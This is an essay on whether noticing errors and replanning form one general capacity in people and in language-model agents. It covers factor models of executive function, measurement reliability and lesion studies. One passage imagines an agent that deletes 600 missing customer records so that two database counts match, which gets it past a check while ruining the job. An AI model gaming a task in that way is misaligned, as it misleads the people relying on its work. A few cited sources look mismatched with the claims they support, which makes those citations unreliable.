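# Is noticing errors and replanning one general capacity? Evidence from people and from AI models

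## The question and how it could be settled

When a plan goes wrong, whoever is carrying it out has to notice, find the fault and look for another way to reach the goal. Psychologists treat these skills as part of executive function, the mental processes, such as holding back a habit or switching between tasks, that direct attention, memory and action towards a goal. They have argued for decades over whether executive function is one ability or several. Many now speak of its "unity and diversity". *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function* (Friedman and Robbins, 2021) traces this phrase to a 1972 description of patients with damage to the front of the brain.

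The same question now arises for AI. A language model is a system trained to predict the next word in a text (Kearns, 2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). A language-model agent is a model that acts in steps, for example by running code or clicking through web pages, and receives the result of each step before choosing the next. Agents make mistakes in the middle of long jobs, often with nobody watching. The single-capacity answer is that one ability to notice errors and replan serves all kinds of task, while the several-capacities answer is that noticing and replanning draw on separate abilities.

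The answer affects forecasts of how soon AI systems could work without supervision. If agents use one capacity for every task, a single advance in training could make them more self-reliant in many kinds of work at about the same time, with little warning for the people who oversee them. If they use several, the weakest may hold them back for longer, and forecasters can infer less from progress in one kind of work about progress in another.

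### What it takes to recover from a failed step

A baker needs a birthday cake on the table at four o'clock and plans to buy the ingredients, mix the batter, bake it, ice the cake and carry it to the party. At step three the cake comes out of the oven flat. Seeing that something is wrong is detection. The baker then finds the baking powder unopened in the cupboard. Tracing the mistake to step two, although it only showed in step three, is localisation. Mixing a new batter with the powder in it would be correction. But it is half past three and there are no eggs left, so the baker cuts up the flat sponge and makes a trifle. This is replanning, which means replacing the remaining steps of a plan after it has failed or circumstances have changed.

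Suppose an agent has to move a shop's 10,000 customer records to a new database overnight without losing any. It exports the records, creates an empty table and, in step three, loads the records into it. It then has to point the shop's website at the new table (step four) and shut down the old database. The load finishes without an error message, but only 9,400 records arrive. Unless the agent counts them, it will miss the failure and carry on to step four. If it detects the failure, it may then find that the surname column it created in step two is too narrow for long names. It can widen the column and load the records again. If a second load would run past opening time, it needs a new plan, such as leaving the old database running for another day.

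Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, turns the first three of these into separate tests on mathematics problems. For detection, the model judges whether a solution is right. For localisation, it names the step where the first error occurs, and for correction it produces a solution with the right final answer. Correction doesn't always depend on the other two, because an agent that runs the whole job again may succeed without learning what was wrong, or even that anything was. People may do something similar. *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks* examines whether typists can repair slips they are unaware of making. It is also common for people to find a fault and be unable to fix it.

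Replanning also comes in degrees. Robotics researchers distinguish building an entirely new plan from plan repair, which keeps whatever still works in the old one. The trifle is a repair because it keeps the sponge. *I Won't Know Until I Try* (2026) describes a robot planner that first tries to keep the unexecuted steps in their old order, recalculating only the positions and movements. If it finds no workable plan in time, it drops that restriction.

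An agent can notice an error and replan without keeping to its original goal. Suppose it deletes the 600 missing customers from the old database so that the two counts match. It has noticed the discrepancy and found a way past it, but it has ruined the job. The agent would still get full marks on a test that scored only whether it got past the obstacle. *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample* describes a related failure in people, which psychologists call goal neglect, in which someone can state a rule but makes no attempt to follow it. For agents, the usual term is goal drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a tendency to deviate from an original objective, and reports that some of the agents tested could identify the right goal but failed to pursue it effectively.

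### Two meanings of "one capacity"

"One capacity" can mean that agents that notice errors well also replan well, which is a claim about components. It can also mean that agents that recover well from errors in coding also do so on the web or in the kitchen, which is a claim about domains. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. An agent might be excellent at both noticing and replanning when it writes code, but poor at both when it books flights. Its noticing and replanning would then go together, but its performance in one domain wouldn't predict its performance in the other. Another agent might notice errors in every domain but be unable to work around them in any, in which case noticing would be general across domains but separate from replanning.

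Much of the disagreement over domains is about what counts as part of the capacity. Noticing that a cake is too flat requires an expectation of how cakes look, which is knowledge of a particular domain. A person who has never seen a cake could not tell from general skill alone that this one has failed. A defender of the single-capacity answer can accept this and reply that the machinery for comparing expectation with result is the same in every domain. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the shared part smaller and leaves open how much improving that part would help an agent that lacks the knowledge.

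### What a single capacity would look like in test scores

Suppose researchers give a few hundred programmers, or a hundred models, four tests: noticing errors in code, replanning in code, noticing errors in web tasks and replanning in web tasks. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. At 1, knowing someone's standing on one test fixes their standing on the other. At 0 it gives no clue, and below 0 high scores on one test go with low scores on the other. Here are invented correlations of the kind that a single capacity would produce:

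| | Notice, code | Replan, code | Notice, web | Replan, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice, code** | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| **Replan, code** | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| **Notice, web** | 0.72 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| **Replan, web** | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

And here are some that separate capacities for code and for the web would produce:

| | Notice, code | Replan, code | Notice, web | Replan, web |
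|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice, code** | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Replan, code** | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Notice, web** | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| **Replan, web** | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

A latent factor is an unobserved variable that researchers infer from the way scores on several tests rise and fall together. One factor is enough for the first table. Write *g* for a person's level on it, and each score is then

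score on test *j* = λ*ⱼ* × *g* + a remainder peculiar to test *j*

The loading λ*ⱼ* measures how strongly the test depends on *g*. When scores are standardized, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. The loadings behind the first table are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, so noticing in code and replanning on the web correlate at 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Among people with the same *g*, the four scores would not correlate. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, call this the principle of local independence, and the search for latent factors is a search for variables that satisfy it.

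A single factor can also be ruled out without knowing the loadings. If one factor explains all the correlations, then splitting the four tests into two pairs and multiplying the two pairs' correlations gives the same product however the tests are paired. In the first table, the product is 0.40 for all three pairings (0.72 × 0.56 twice, and 0.63 × 0.64). In the second, it is 0.40 for one pairing and 0 for the other two, so a single factor cannot explain those correlations.

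The second table shows a split by domain. With a split by component, noticing in code would go with noticing on the web, and neither would predict replanning. With both splits at once, every number off the diagonal would be zero. Benchmarks are the standard sets of questions or tasks on which researchers score AI models. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes the two extremes for them: a separate, uncorrelated ability for each benchmark, or one general factor behind them all. It calls the first a naive assumption of many leaderboards.

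Real tables are less clear than either of these. A test of noticing errors on the web also measures reading speed and familiarity with websites. Psychologists call this problem task impurity. It lowers the correlations between single tests, so researchers give several tests of each ability and extract what they have in common, as Friedman and Robbins explain. A weak correlation between two tests is therefore poor evidence for separate capacities.

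Strong correlations are also imperfect evidence for a single capacity, because anything that makes some people or some models better at everything will produce them. In people that could be schooling or motivation, and in language models the obvious candidate is size. Kearns argues that the factors researchers extract from benchmark scores are often proxies for model size. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores, but that factor could be a general ability or could mostly reflect model size.

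### Why a factor across people need not be a part inside one person

A factor describes differences between individuals. If everyone had an identical organ for noticing errors, no factor would reveal it, because nobody would differ in it. A clean single factor can also appear when no single mechanism produces it.

van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, compare two things a factor might be. A set of cheap thermometers agree because temperature causes all the readings. An economic index also summarises many numbers, but it causes none of them. One way to get an index without a thermometer is overlap: any two tests draw on some of the same basic processes, so their scores correlate. Another is mutualism, in which abilities help each other grow, as language helps other kinds of thinking and they help language. In the mutualism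 model, once growth has stopped, the level *x* of ability *i* is

*xᵢ* = *Kᵢ* + Σ *Mᵢⱼ xⱼ* (summing over the other abilities *j*)

where *Kᵢ* is the ability's own limit and *Mᵢⱼ* is the strength of the help it gets from ability *j*. Take four abilities whose limits vary equally and are wholly unrelated to each other, and set every *M* to 0.2. Every pair of abilities then correlates at 0.67. A single factor fits that table perfectly, and the model contains no such thing.

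Borsboom and colleagues conclude that a model of differences between people does not justify causal claims about what happens within one person. Those claims require studying individuals over time. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (2020), Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues had 101 young adults do nine memory and speed tasks on about 100 days each. They compared how task scores correlated across people with how they correlated across days within each person. The general factor was much less prominent within people than between them, and the within-person pattern differed from one person to the next.

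This matters for AI forecasts, which are mostly about change. A forecaster wants to know what else improves when a developer makes agents better at noticing their errors in code. Even high correlations across a hundred finished models don't show that.

### Evidence beyond correlations

Damage can separate abilities that normally go together. Suppose a patient with a brain injury can still notice errors but can no longer replan. The two abilities may be separate, or replanning may just be harder, so that any injury would affect it first. A second patient who can replan but can't notice errors would count against the explanation based on difficulty. Neuropsychologists call this pair of cases a double dissociation. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, argues that even this doesn't prove the parts are separate, but only supports separate parts as the best available explanation. The inference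 also depends on some large assumptions: that the mind has somewhat independent components, that injury removes components without adding or rearranging them, and that healthy people share the same layout. Researchers can damage a language model far more precisely than a stroke damages a brain, and can repeat the experiment at will. But a damaged model may be in a state that never came up in its training, so *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) treats the results as a stress test, not as a description of what the missing part normally does.

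In a planted-error experiment, the researcher inserts a mistake in a model's work and sees whether the model corrects it. Because the researcher knows where the mistake is, they can score detection, localisation and correction separately, and they can give every model the same mistake. Using the same mistake matters because models otherwise make different ones. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes, in which case a low correction rate may reflect hard errors more than poor skill. The drawback is that the model did not make the planted error itself, so the result may not show how well it corrects its own errors. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, found that Google's Gemma 3 27B was better at rejecting wrong answers they had supplied than wrong answers of its own.

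Researchers can avoid that problem by reading the logs of agents' real tasks and calculating the recovery rate, the share of an agent's errors that it repairs itself. Of all the designs, this one comes closest to measuring what forecasters care about, but its results are the hardest to interpret. Each agent meets a different set of errors, a retry that works by luck looks the same as a repair based on a diagnosis, and the rate omits errors that neither the agent nor the researchers notice.

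Training studies test for transfer, which is improvement on tasks that weren't practiced. If practice at fixing code also makes an agent better at recovering from errors on web tasks, the two skills share something that training can change, which a correlation can't establish. What they share may still be modest, such as a habit of checking one's work twice. A lack of transfer doesn't rule out a general capacity, since the training may have taught tricks specific to code without changing that capacity.

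Researchers can also look inside language models for a shared mechanism. A common method is the probe, a simple classifier trained to detect from a model's internal activity whether the model has made an error. If a probe built on one kind of task works on another, the two tasks share a signal. Kumaran and colleagues report that the signal for "this answer is wrong" carried over between two tasks but the signal for "this error is fixable" did not. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) cautions that finding an error signal inside a model does not establish that the model uses it when it writes. To test that, researchers have to interfere with the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes. To support a claim of one general capacity, the behaviour would have to change in more than one kind of task.

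## How tests of executive function correlate in people

Most of the evidence on whether people have one executive ability or several comes from correlations between short laboratory tasks. *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions* (Miyake, Friedman and colleagues, 2000) set the pattern that later studies have followed and sometimes failed to repeat. Miyake and colleagues gave 137 students at the University of Colorado nine simple tasks, three for each of three functions: inhibition (holding back an automatic response), updating (replacing what is in memory with newer information) and shifting (switching between tasks). They did not include planning among the nine because they wanted functions they could define precisely.

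### Nine tasks and three factors

The antisaccade task measures inhibition. A student looks at the centre of a screen. A black square flashes on one side, and then an arrow appears on the other side for 150 milliseconds before a grey pattern covers it. The student's eyes tend to jump to the square, and if they do, the student will probably miss the arrow. The score is the share of 90 arrows whose direction the student reports correctly.

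In letter memory, one of the updating tasks, letters appear one at a time, and after each new letter the student says the last four aloud. The list stops without warning, and the student recalls the final four. One shifting task shows pairs such as "7G" in different quarters of the screen. If the pair is in the top half, the student says whether the number is odd or even, and if it is in the bottom half, whether the letter is a vowel or a consonant. The score is the extra time the student needs when the question changes, compared with blocks that ask only one question, and it averaged about half a second.

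No two of the nine tasks correlated above 0.34. To reduce the influence of the other abilities each task draws on, Miyake and colleagues extracted a latent factor from what each set of three tasks had in common, then correlated the factors. Updating and inhibition correlated at 0.63, updating and shifting at 0.56, and inhibition and shifting at 0.42.

They then tested whether one factor would fit the data as well as three. The chi-square statistic measures the gap between the correlations a model predicts and the ones in the data, so a lower value means a better fit. It was 36.2 for one factor and 20.3 for three. A model with more adjustable numbers always fits at least as closely, and the three-factor model has three more, so the improvement had to exceed 7.8 to count as more than luck. It was 15.9. A model with three unrelated factors fit worst, at 47.0. The functions therefore overlap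 but aren't the same, a pattern called "unity and diversity".

The evidence for separate executive functions was weaker than the paper's fame suggests. The one-factor model fit the data acceptably, though less well than the model with separate factors. Merging only updating and inhibition raised chi-square by 4.0, just above the 3.8 needed to reject the merger. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between those two factors ran from 0.30 to 0.96, so they could overlap modestly or almost completely.

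The study also provides more evidence about components than about domains. Its tasks used words, tones, shapes and numbers, but all were brief exercises with explicit instructions. A correlation between letter memory and the antisaccade task therefore does little to settle the dispute over domains, which *The Psychometric Structure of Executive Functions* describes as one between generality and specificity.

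### A common factor, and nothing left over for inhibition

Friedman and Miyake later rearranged the model. Instead of three correlated factors, they let all nine tasks depend on one common factor and gave the updating and shifting tasks an additional factor each. A score on a shifting task is then

score = *a* × common factor + *b* × shifting-specific factor + a remainder peculiar to the task

where *a* and *b* are loadings. They tried to give inhibition a factor of its own too, but in a large sample of twins there was nothing for it to explain. Once the common factor was in the model, the inhibition tasks had no further variation in common.

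*Miyake Revisited* (Demeyer, De Pue and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to interpret this. The common factor may be inhibition itself, since switching to one task means suppressing another. Or it may be the ability to keep a goal active and use it to guide everything else, which is the interpretation Friedman and Miyake prefer. In the antisaccade task, nothing on the screen reminds the student to look away from the square, so a student who briefly loses track of the instruction will look at the square by reflex. On this view, inhibition tasks have no factor of their own because they measure almost nothing except the ability to keep a goal active.

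They take the shifting-specific factor to be flexibility, or how easily a person moves to a new task. It sometimes correlates with other measures in the opposite direction from the common factor. When the twins were between 14 months and three years old, Friedman's group had shown them a glitter wand and told them not to touch it for 30 seconds. At 17, the children who had shown better restraint scored 0.60 standard deviations higher than the others on the common factor, but 0.42 lower on the shifting-specific one. Someone whose plan has failed needs to keep the goal but drop the plan. If these abilities are partly opposed, a person who is good at keeping the goal may be worse than average at dropping the plan, which would count somewhat against the single-capacity answer.

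Twins' scores on the common factor at 17 and at 23 correlated at 0.82, so the factor reflects more than performance on one day of testing. Genetic differences accounted for more than three quarters of its variation. This doesn't show that the factor is a single mechanism, since height is also stable and highly heritable, and thousands of genes contribute to it.

### How well the models replicate

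*The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions* (Karr, Areshenkoff and colleagues, 2018) reviewed factor analyses of 46 samples with 9,756 people in all. Studies of preschool children usually found one or two factors, and studies of schoolchildren found three. Studies of adolescents and adults mostly supported either three factors or Friedman and Miyake's common-factor model, while those of older adults found two or three factors. This pattern suggests that a single ability divides as children grow. Karr and colleagues point out that it may also arise because researchers give young children fewer tests, often only two per function, which makes separate factors harder to find even if they exist.

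To check how sturdy the published models were, they then simulated 5,000 new samples from each of 21 published correlation tables and fitted seven rival models to every sample. They counted a model as accepted if the calculation reached a proper solution and the fit passed a conventional threshold. The ranges below show average acceptance rates under two common measures of fit, using the more lenient threshold for each. The column for young people excludes preschool children.

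| Model | Adults | Children and adolescents |
|---|---|---|
| Common factor plus updating and shifting | 41–42% | 21–31% |
| Three correlated factors | 25–32% | 11–21% |
| One factor | 8–13% | 32–36% |

So the best model for adults failed more often than it passed. With stricter thresholds, its acceptance rate fell to between 13% and 17%. Karr and colleagues also found that the model endorsed in each original study passed in only 33% to 44% of the simulated samples.

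Yet every published study reported a model that fitted well, and none reported failing to find a known structure. Karr and colleagues infer that failed attempts go unpublished, and that researchers may have swapped tests or scoring methods until a model fitted. I think they are right that the published results are biased, though the acceptance rates alone overstate how much.

Even a true model will often fail in small samples, and only a fifth of the studies were large enough by the usual standard of statistical power. The absence of any published failures is harder to explain without bias in what was reported or published.

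The common-factor model passed more often in larger studies. In three adult studies that used the same set of tasks, it passed in at least 72% of the simulated samples. But on the measure of fit that penalises complicated models, it did clearly better than the competing models in at most 22% of samples.

Demeyer and colleagues repeated the 2000 study with 247 students, nearly twice the original sample, and an openly available set of nine tasks, seven of them adapted from the original. They conclude that the three-factor model fits best, but their results don't clearly separate it from the one-factor model. Chi-square was 40.1 for one factor and 34.7 for three, and the difference of 5.4 is below the 7.8 needed to prefer three factors under the test used in 2000. The common-factor model had the lowest chi-square, 27.3, but one of its standardised loadings was 14.7, which is impossible because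 such a loading cannot exceed 1.

### Noisy scores and the missing inhibition factor

One reason for the trouble is arithmetic. Many of these scores are differences between two reaction times, such as the time to name the ink colour of a mismatched colour word minus the time to name it when the word matches (the Stroop task). The subtraction is meant to remove general speed and leave only the executive part. It also removes most of the stable differences between people while keeping the noise from both measurements. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that isn't noise. If two conditions vary equally, each has reliability *R*, and they correlate at *r*, then

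reliability of the difference = (*R* − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

If two measurements each have a reliability of 0.95 and correlate at 0.90, the difference between them has a reliability of only 0.5. Löffler, Frischkorn and colleagues (2024) found a similar drop in *The common factor of executive functions*. Average reaction times in their three inhibition tasks had reliabilities of 0.98 or 0.99, but the difference scores had reliabilities of 0.28, 0.66 and 0.77.

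Experimenters favour tasks such as the Stroop because nearly everyone shows the effect to a similar degree. That makes the effect easy to reproduce but leaves little of the variation between people that correlations depend on. Hedge, Powell and Sumner named this the reliability paradox in 2018.

Because of measurement noise, two tests of the same ability can correlate no higher than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. In Demeyer and colleagues' data, the Stroop score had a reliability of only 0.20, and the go/no-go task, in which people must withhold a response to one colour, had a reliability of 0.67. The highest possible correlation between them is therefore 0.37, so a weak correlation is little evidence that they measure different abilities. But the antisaccade task had a reliability of 0.81, so it could correlate with go/no-go at up to 0.74, and the actual correlation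 was 0.13. Correcting for noise raises that only to 0.18. The same correction raises the correlation between the antisaccade and stop-signal tasks in the study from 2000 from 0.19 to 0.23. Even after correction, these two correlations are too weak to suggest a strong common ability.

Rey-Mermet and colleagues used 11 tasks to look for a common inhibition ability. Löffler and colleagues report that the study found no coherent pattern across the whole set, only two correlated factors, one for holding back habitual responses and one for ignoring distractions. Rey-Mermet and colleagues later scored another set of tasks by accuracy instead of speed and again found no coherent structure. Other groups used statistical models that separate out trial-to-trial noise and didn't find a common inhibition factor either.

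Friedman and Miyake's model has no separate inhibition factor, but it still requires inhibition tasks to correlate with each other, because all of them are supposed to depend heavily on the common factor. If the tasks barely correlate, either they are poor measures of keeping a goal active or there isn't much of a common ability to measure.

### Speed, intelligence and overlapping processes

Löffler and colleagues argue that the tasks correlate mostly because they all depend on speed. Instead of using difference scores, they estimated each person's drift rate, which is how quickly the person gathers evidence towards a decision. They based this estimate on the full spread of reaction times for right and wrong answers. Measured this way, the inhibition, updating and shifting factors correlated at between 0.75 and 0.89, and a single common factor accounted for nearly everything they shared.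 They then added three tasks that need very little executive control, such as judging whether "A" and "a" are the same letter. A speed factor drawn from those tasks completely explained the common executive factor.

That is a serious challenge to the idea that the common factor measures goal-keeping, but it isn't decisive. The final model fell slightly short of the researchers' own thresholds for acceptable fit. The drift rates came from the harder condition of each task without subtracting the easier one, so they included general speed, and finding anything beyond it depended on how well the model could separate the two. The standard drift model also assumes that evidence builds up at a constant rate, which is a poor description of tasks where a distraction misleads people before they reach the right answer. Causation could also run the other way, because a person who keeps the instruction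 firmly in mind may gather evidence faster even when the task is only to compare two letters.

Draheim and colleagues reply differently, by building better tasks. Their tasks get harder when a person does well and easier when the person does badly, and the score is the difficulty level at which the person settles. They obtained a coherent factor for attentional control, a term that *Advancing the understanding of individual differences in attentional control* (2020) treats as another name for executive function. Processing speed did not explain this factor's links with intelligence. Löffler and colleagues object that Draheim's speed tests, which had people compare patterns, measured a different kind of speed from the one in their own study. Nobody has yet settled the matter by giving the same people the new control tasks and both kinds of speed test.

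Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning, probably accounts for part of what the tasks share, because any test with new rules requires some reasoning. But two studies suggest that the common executive factor and intelligence are not the same thing. Löffler and colleagues found that they correlated at 0.43, which means that they shared less than a fifth of their variation. In 2006, Friedman's group had found that updating was closely related to intelligence, while inhibition and shifting were not.

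Process overlap theory, which Kovacs and Conway proposed in 2016, explains the correlations between tests without assuming a common ability. It holds that solving a problem requires several separate executive processes and domain-specific skills, such as vocabulary. Different tests use different but overlapping sets of these processes. If two tests each depend equally on five unrelated processes and share three of them, their scores will correlate at 0.6, although no single process is responsible. Many tests that overlap in this way will produce a general factor.

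Kovacs and Conway add that executive processes act as a bottleneck. The chance of solving a problem is roughly the chance of meeting its executive demands multiplied by the chance of meeting its domain demands. Someone with a 90% chance of knowing the vocabulary and a 50% chance of meeting the executive demands will solve the problem 45% of the time, and a perfect vocabulary would raise that only to 50%. This explains why tests with heavy executive demands tend to correlate with all other tests. It also predicts stronger correlations among people with low scores, because executive processes limit their performance more often.

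Model fit cannot show whether the common-ability account or process overlap theory is right, because both predict a general factor. The common-ability model is simpler and fits about as well. The two accounts differ on what would happen if someone improved one process. Under process overlap theory, the improvement would help with all the tasks that use that process, and only those. The theory therefore implies several capacities rather than one, although improving a single widely used process could still produce gains across many kinds of task.

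### What the tests leave out

Scores on executive tasks correlate only weakly with what people report about their self-control, though the two should agree if the tasks measured how well people keep to their goals. In 2013, Toplak, West and Stanovich reviewed 20 studies that had used both tasks and questionnaires. Of 286 correlations between the two, only 24% were statistically significant, and the median was 0.19. The reviewers suggest that tasks measure what a person can do for a few minutes when an experimenter has set the goal, while questionnaires measure how the person pursues goals in ordinary life, without instructions.

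Eisenberg and colleagues found a similar gap in 2019, after giving 522 adults a large collection of tasks and questionnaires on self-regulation. Task scores were only weakly related to questionnaire scores. Questionnaires modestly predicted outcomes in people's lives, and tasks mostly didn't. The comparison somewhat favours the questionnaires, since people also reported the outcomes themselves. Noisy task scores must also account for some of the disagreement. Combining several tasks helps. In the twin sample, the common executive factor correlated at −0.35 with a broad tendency towards problems such as attention deficits and substance use. Weigard and colleagues, whose work Löffler and colleagues describe, combined drift rates from seven tasks into a factor that was related to self-reported control. So the tasks measure something that matters outside the laboratory, but a single score poorly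 predicts how a particular person will behave there.

A more basic limitation is that these tasks hardly test how people recover from errors. The reaction-time scores in the study by Miyake and colleagues come from correct trials wherever a task has separate trials, so the moments after a mistake mostly drop out of the analysis. The accuracy scores count mistakes without recording whether the student noticed them. In one updating task, students count high, medium and low tones and press a button at every fourth tone of each pitch. If they press at the wrong time, the computer resets the count for that pitch to zero so that one lapse won't spoil the rest of the score. This makes sense for measuring memory, but it means the student doesn't have to recover from the mistake. Even in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle the students did separately, the researchers analyzed wrong moves only up to the first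 one.

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, another of the additional tests, came closest to measuring replanning. Students sort cards by colour, number or shape without knowing which is correct, and the screen shows "right" or "wrong" after each card. Once they have sorted eight in a row correctly, the rule changes, and the score counts how often they stick to the old one. The shifting factor predicted this score with a coefficient of 0.38, or about 14% of the variation. But students don't have to notice their own errors, because the computer points out each one, and to replan they only have to choose between the two remaining rules.

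## Planning and replanning in people: puzzles, errands and brain injury

Psychologists test planning directly, mainly with puzzles and sets of errands that people have to organise themselves. Some people with brain injuries score well on intelligence tests but can't complete the errands. Their cases suggest that carrying out a plan requires abilities that ordinary tests don't measure, though there are few such patients and psychologists disagree about what is wrong with them.

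### The tower puzzles

The Tower of London has three coloured balls and three pegs, which hold three balls, two balls and one. The solver moves one ball at a time and tries to reach a target arrangement in as few moves as possible. Suppose all three balls start on the long peg, with red on top, green in the middle and blue at the bottom. The target has blue where it is now, and green on the middle peg with red on top of it. Since red belongs on the middle peg and is free to go there at once, that is the tempting first move. But green has to go underneath it. The shortest solution is:

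1. Move red to the short peg.
2. Move green to the middle peg.
3. Move red on top of green.

A solver who puts red on the middle peg and notices the mistake at once can move red to the short peg and finish in four moves. A solver who moves green to the short peg before noticing needs five, because red then has to go back to the long peg to make room for green.

The Tower of Hanoi uses discs of different sizes on three equal pegs, and no disc may sit on a smaller one. To move a stack of *n* discs, the solver moves the smaller ones out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the smaller ones back on top. Each extra disc therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so *n* discs take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is seven for three discs and 31 for five.

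*Normative Data for the D-KEFS Tower Test in Greek Adult Population* reports that scores on the Tower of London and the Tower of Hanoi correlate at between 0.37 and 0.61, and concludes that the two puzzles measure different aspects of executive function. Measurement noise could explain much of why the correlations fall short of 1. *Epidemiology of body dysmorphic disorder among adolescents* cites estimates of the Tower of London's reliability that range from 0.33 to 0.60 for consistency within one sitting, and 0.74 for scores a week apart. If its reliability were 0.33, its correlation with the Tower of Hanoi could be no higher than 0.57, even if the Tower of Hanoi were measured perfectly. If both puzzles had a reliability of 0.74, the highest possible correlation would be 0.74.

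Researchers don't agree on which executive abilities the puzzles need. Miyake and colleagues found that only their inhibition factor predicted scores on the Tower of Hanoi. This is plausible because success depends on holding back moves that look right, as *Left-handers look before they leap* explains. But *Normative Data for the D-KEFS Tower Test in Greek Adult Population* reports that inhibition and working memory predict scores on the Tower of London, not the Tower of Hanoi. In *An Exploration of the Factor Structure of Executive Functioning in Children*, Messer, Bernardi and colleagues (2018) found that planning in 128 children grouped with switching, working memory and fluency, while inhibition was separate. They tested planning by having the children sort cards into groups, so part of the disagreement is over what counts as planning.

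Studies of brain injury give more consistent results. Shallice and Cipolotti review the two largest in *Prefrontal cortex and neurological impairments of active thought*. One tested 61 patients on the Tower of London, and the other tested 59 on the Tower of Hanoi. In both, patients with damage to the left frontal lobe did worst. In the Tower of Hanoi study, these patients had trouble only with problems that required an early move away from the goal, such as moving red to the short peg, and only when those problems came early in the session.

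The tower puzzles test replanning only in a narrow sense. Solvers can see the whole problem and know exactly what each move will do. The puzzle doesn't change partway through, so they only have to recover from their own bad moves.

### Errands with no reminders

*Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (Shallice and Burgess, 1991) introduced two tests meant to be closer to ordinary life. In the Multiple Errands Test, the patient goes to a London shopping street with a list. Some errands are simple, such as buying a brown loaf, and others take some working out, such as getting the information needed to send a postcard. The patient must also follow rules, including one to spend as little as possible. In the Six Elements Test, the patient has 15 minutes for six easy tasks, which is too little time to finish them. The patient must do some of each, and nothing signals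 when to switch.

Three patients with frontal injuries had severe difficulty with both tests, typically because they spent too long on one task. All three scored well on tests of intelligence, language and perception, and two did well on a range of other frontal tests. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and motivation as causes. They argued that the patients could form an intention but couldn't bring it back to mind later unless something in front of them prompted it. *Personally salient, emotionally negative task contexts provoke goal neglect in depression* adds that patients with frontal damage who fail the Six Elements Test can say that they mean to switch tasks.

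Goel and Grafman studied an architect who had undergone surgery to remove a tumour from the right frontal area. He had an IQ of 125 and kept the basic skills of his profession, but he could no longer work effectively as an architect. According to Shallice and Cipolotti, Goel and Grafman concluded that he could still produce more detailed versions of an idea but couldn't move from it to a different kind of idea. If they were right, he could have noticed that a design was failing but been unable to think of a different kind of design.

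Burgess and colleagues (2000) studied which stage of multitasking goes wrong. They gave 60 patients the Greenwich Test, which requires switching between three tasks over ten minutes, and separately scored how well the patients learned the rules, made a plan, followed it, and afterwards remembered what they had done. Poor plans were associated with damage to the upper side of the right frontal lobe. Breaking rules and failing to switch tasks were associated with damage nearer the front and the midline. Burgess and colleagues proposed that multitasking relies on memory for what one has learned, memory for what one intends to do, and planning, with the last two depending on the first.

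Later work suggests that area 10, at the very front of the brain, is important for acting on intentions. Shallice and Cipolotti describe an experiment in which 45 patients had to press a key every 30 seconds while doing something else. They had a stopwatch to help them. Eight patients with damage to area 10 pressed the key every 48 seconds on average, and the others every 32 seconds. The eight performed normally on comparison tasks that did not involve time.

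A person can make a sensible plan, remember it and still not carry it out. A single ability to plan can't explain this unless returning to the plan at the right moment is a separate ability. A person or agent without that separate ability might never get to the point where replanning would help, because checking on progress is also something they have to remember to do.

### Separate processes in separate regions

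Doctors sometimes call the problems with attention, planning and control that follow frontal damage "dysexecutive syndrome". In 2007 Stuss and Alexander argued that there is no single syndrome of this kind. They had divided patients by the site of their injuries, given them simple timed tasks, and found that different groups failed in different ways. Friedman and Robbins summarise the processes that they proposed:

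| Process | What it does | Damage that impairs it |
|---|---|---|
| Energization | Starts a response and keeps it going | Upper part of the frontal midline |
| Task setting | Links situations to responses and organises the steps of a task | Left side of the frontal lobes |
| Monitoring | Checks performance and adjusts it | Right side of the frontal lobes |

The evidence for monitoring comes from an experiment in which a target appeared three to seven seconds after a warning signal. Healthy people responded 30 to 40 milliseconds faster after long waits than after short ones, because the target becomes more likely to appear as the wait goes on. Patients with damage on the right side were slower after long waits, but they performed normally when the wait was always the same length. Stuss and colleagues inferred that these patients could prepare for a target but failed to register that it had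 not yet appeared.

A later study of 58 people with brain tumours partly confirmed this. In patients with tumours in the right prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobe, the benefit of a long wait fell from 55 milliseconds before surgery to 10 afterwards. Testing the same people twice makes that result fairly convincing. But patients with tumours on the left had a benefit of only 15 to 25 milliseconds both before and after surgery, so monitoring may not depend only on the right side. Registering that a light has not come on is also very different from noticing that 600 customer records are missing.

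Stuss and Alexander divide executive function into separate processes, each of which is supposed to serve every kind of task. An injury that impairs monitoring should therefore make someone worse at catching mistakes both in the kitchen and at the office. Few of the lesion studies test this, because they use different tasks for different processes instead of testing each process in several domains.

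The right frontal lobe also seems to matter for finding a new approach. In the harder part of the Hayling test, people hear a sentence such as "The ship sank very close to the ..." and have to finish it with an unrelated word, such as "banana". After a few sentences, healthy people usually find a trick, such as choosing an object in the room before the next sentence begins. Robinson and colleagues gave the test to 90 patients with frontal damage. Those with damage on the right side took more than four times as long as healthy people, made more than three times as many errors, and seldom used such a trick.

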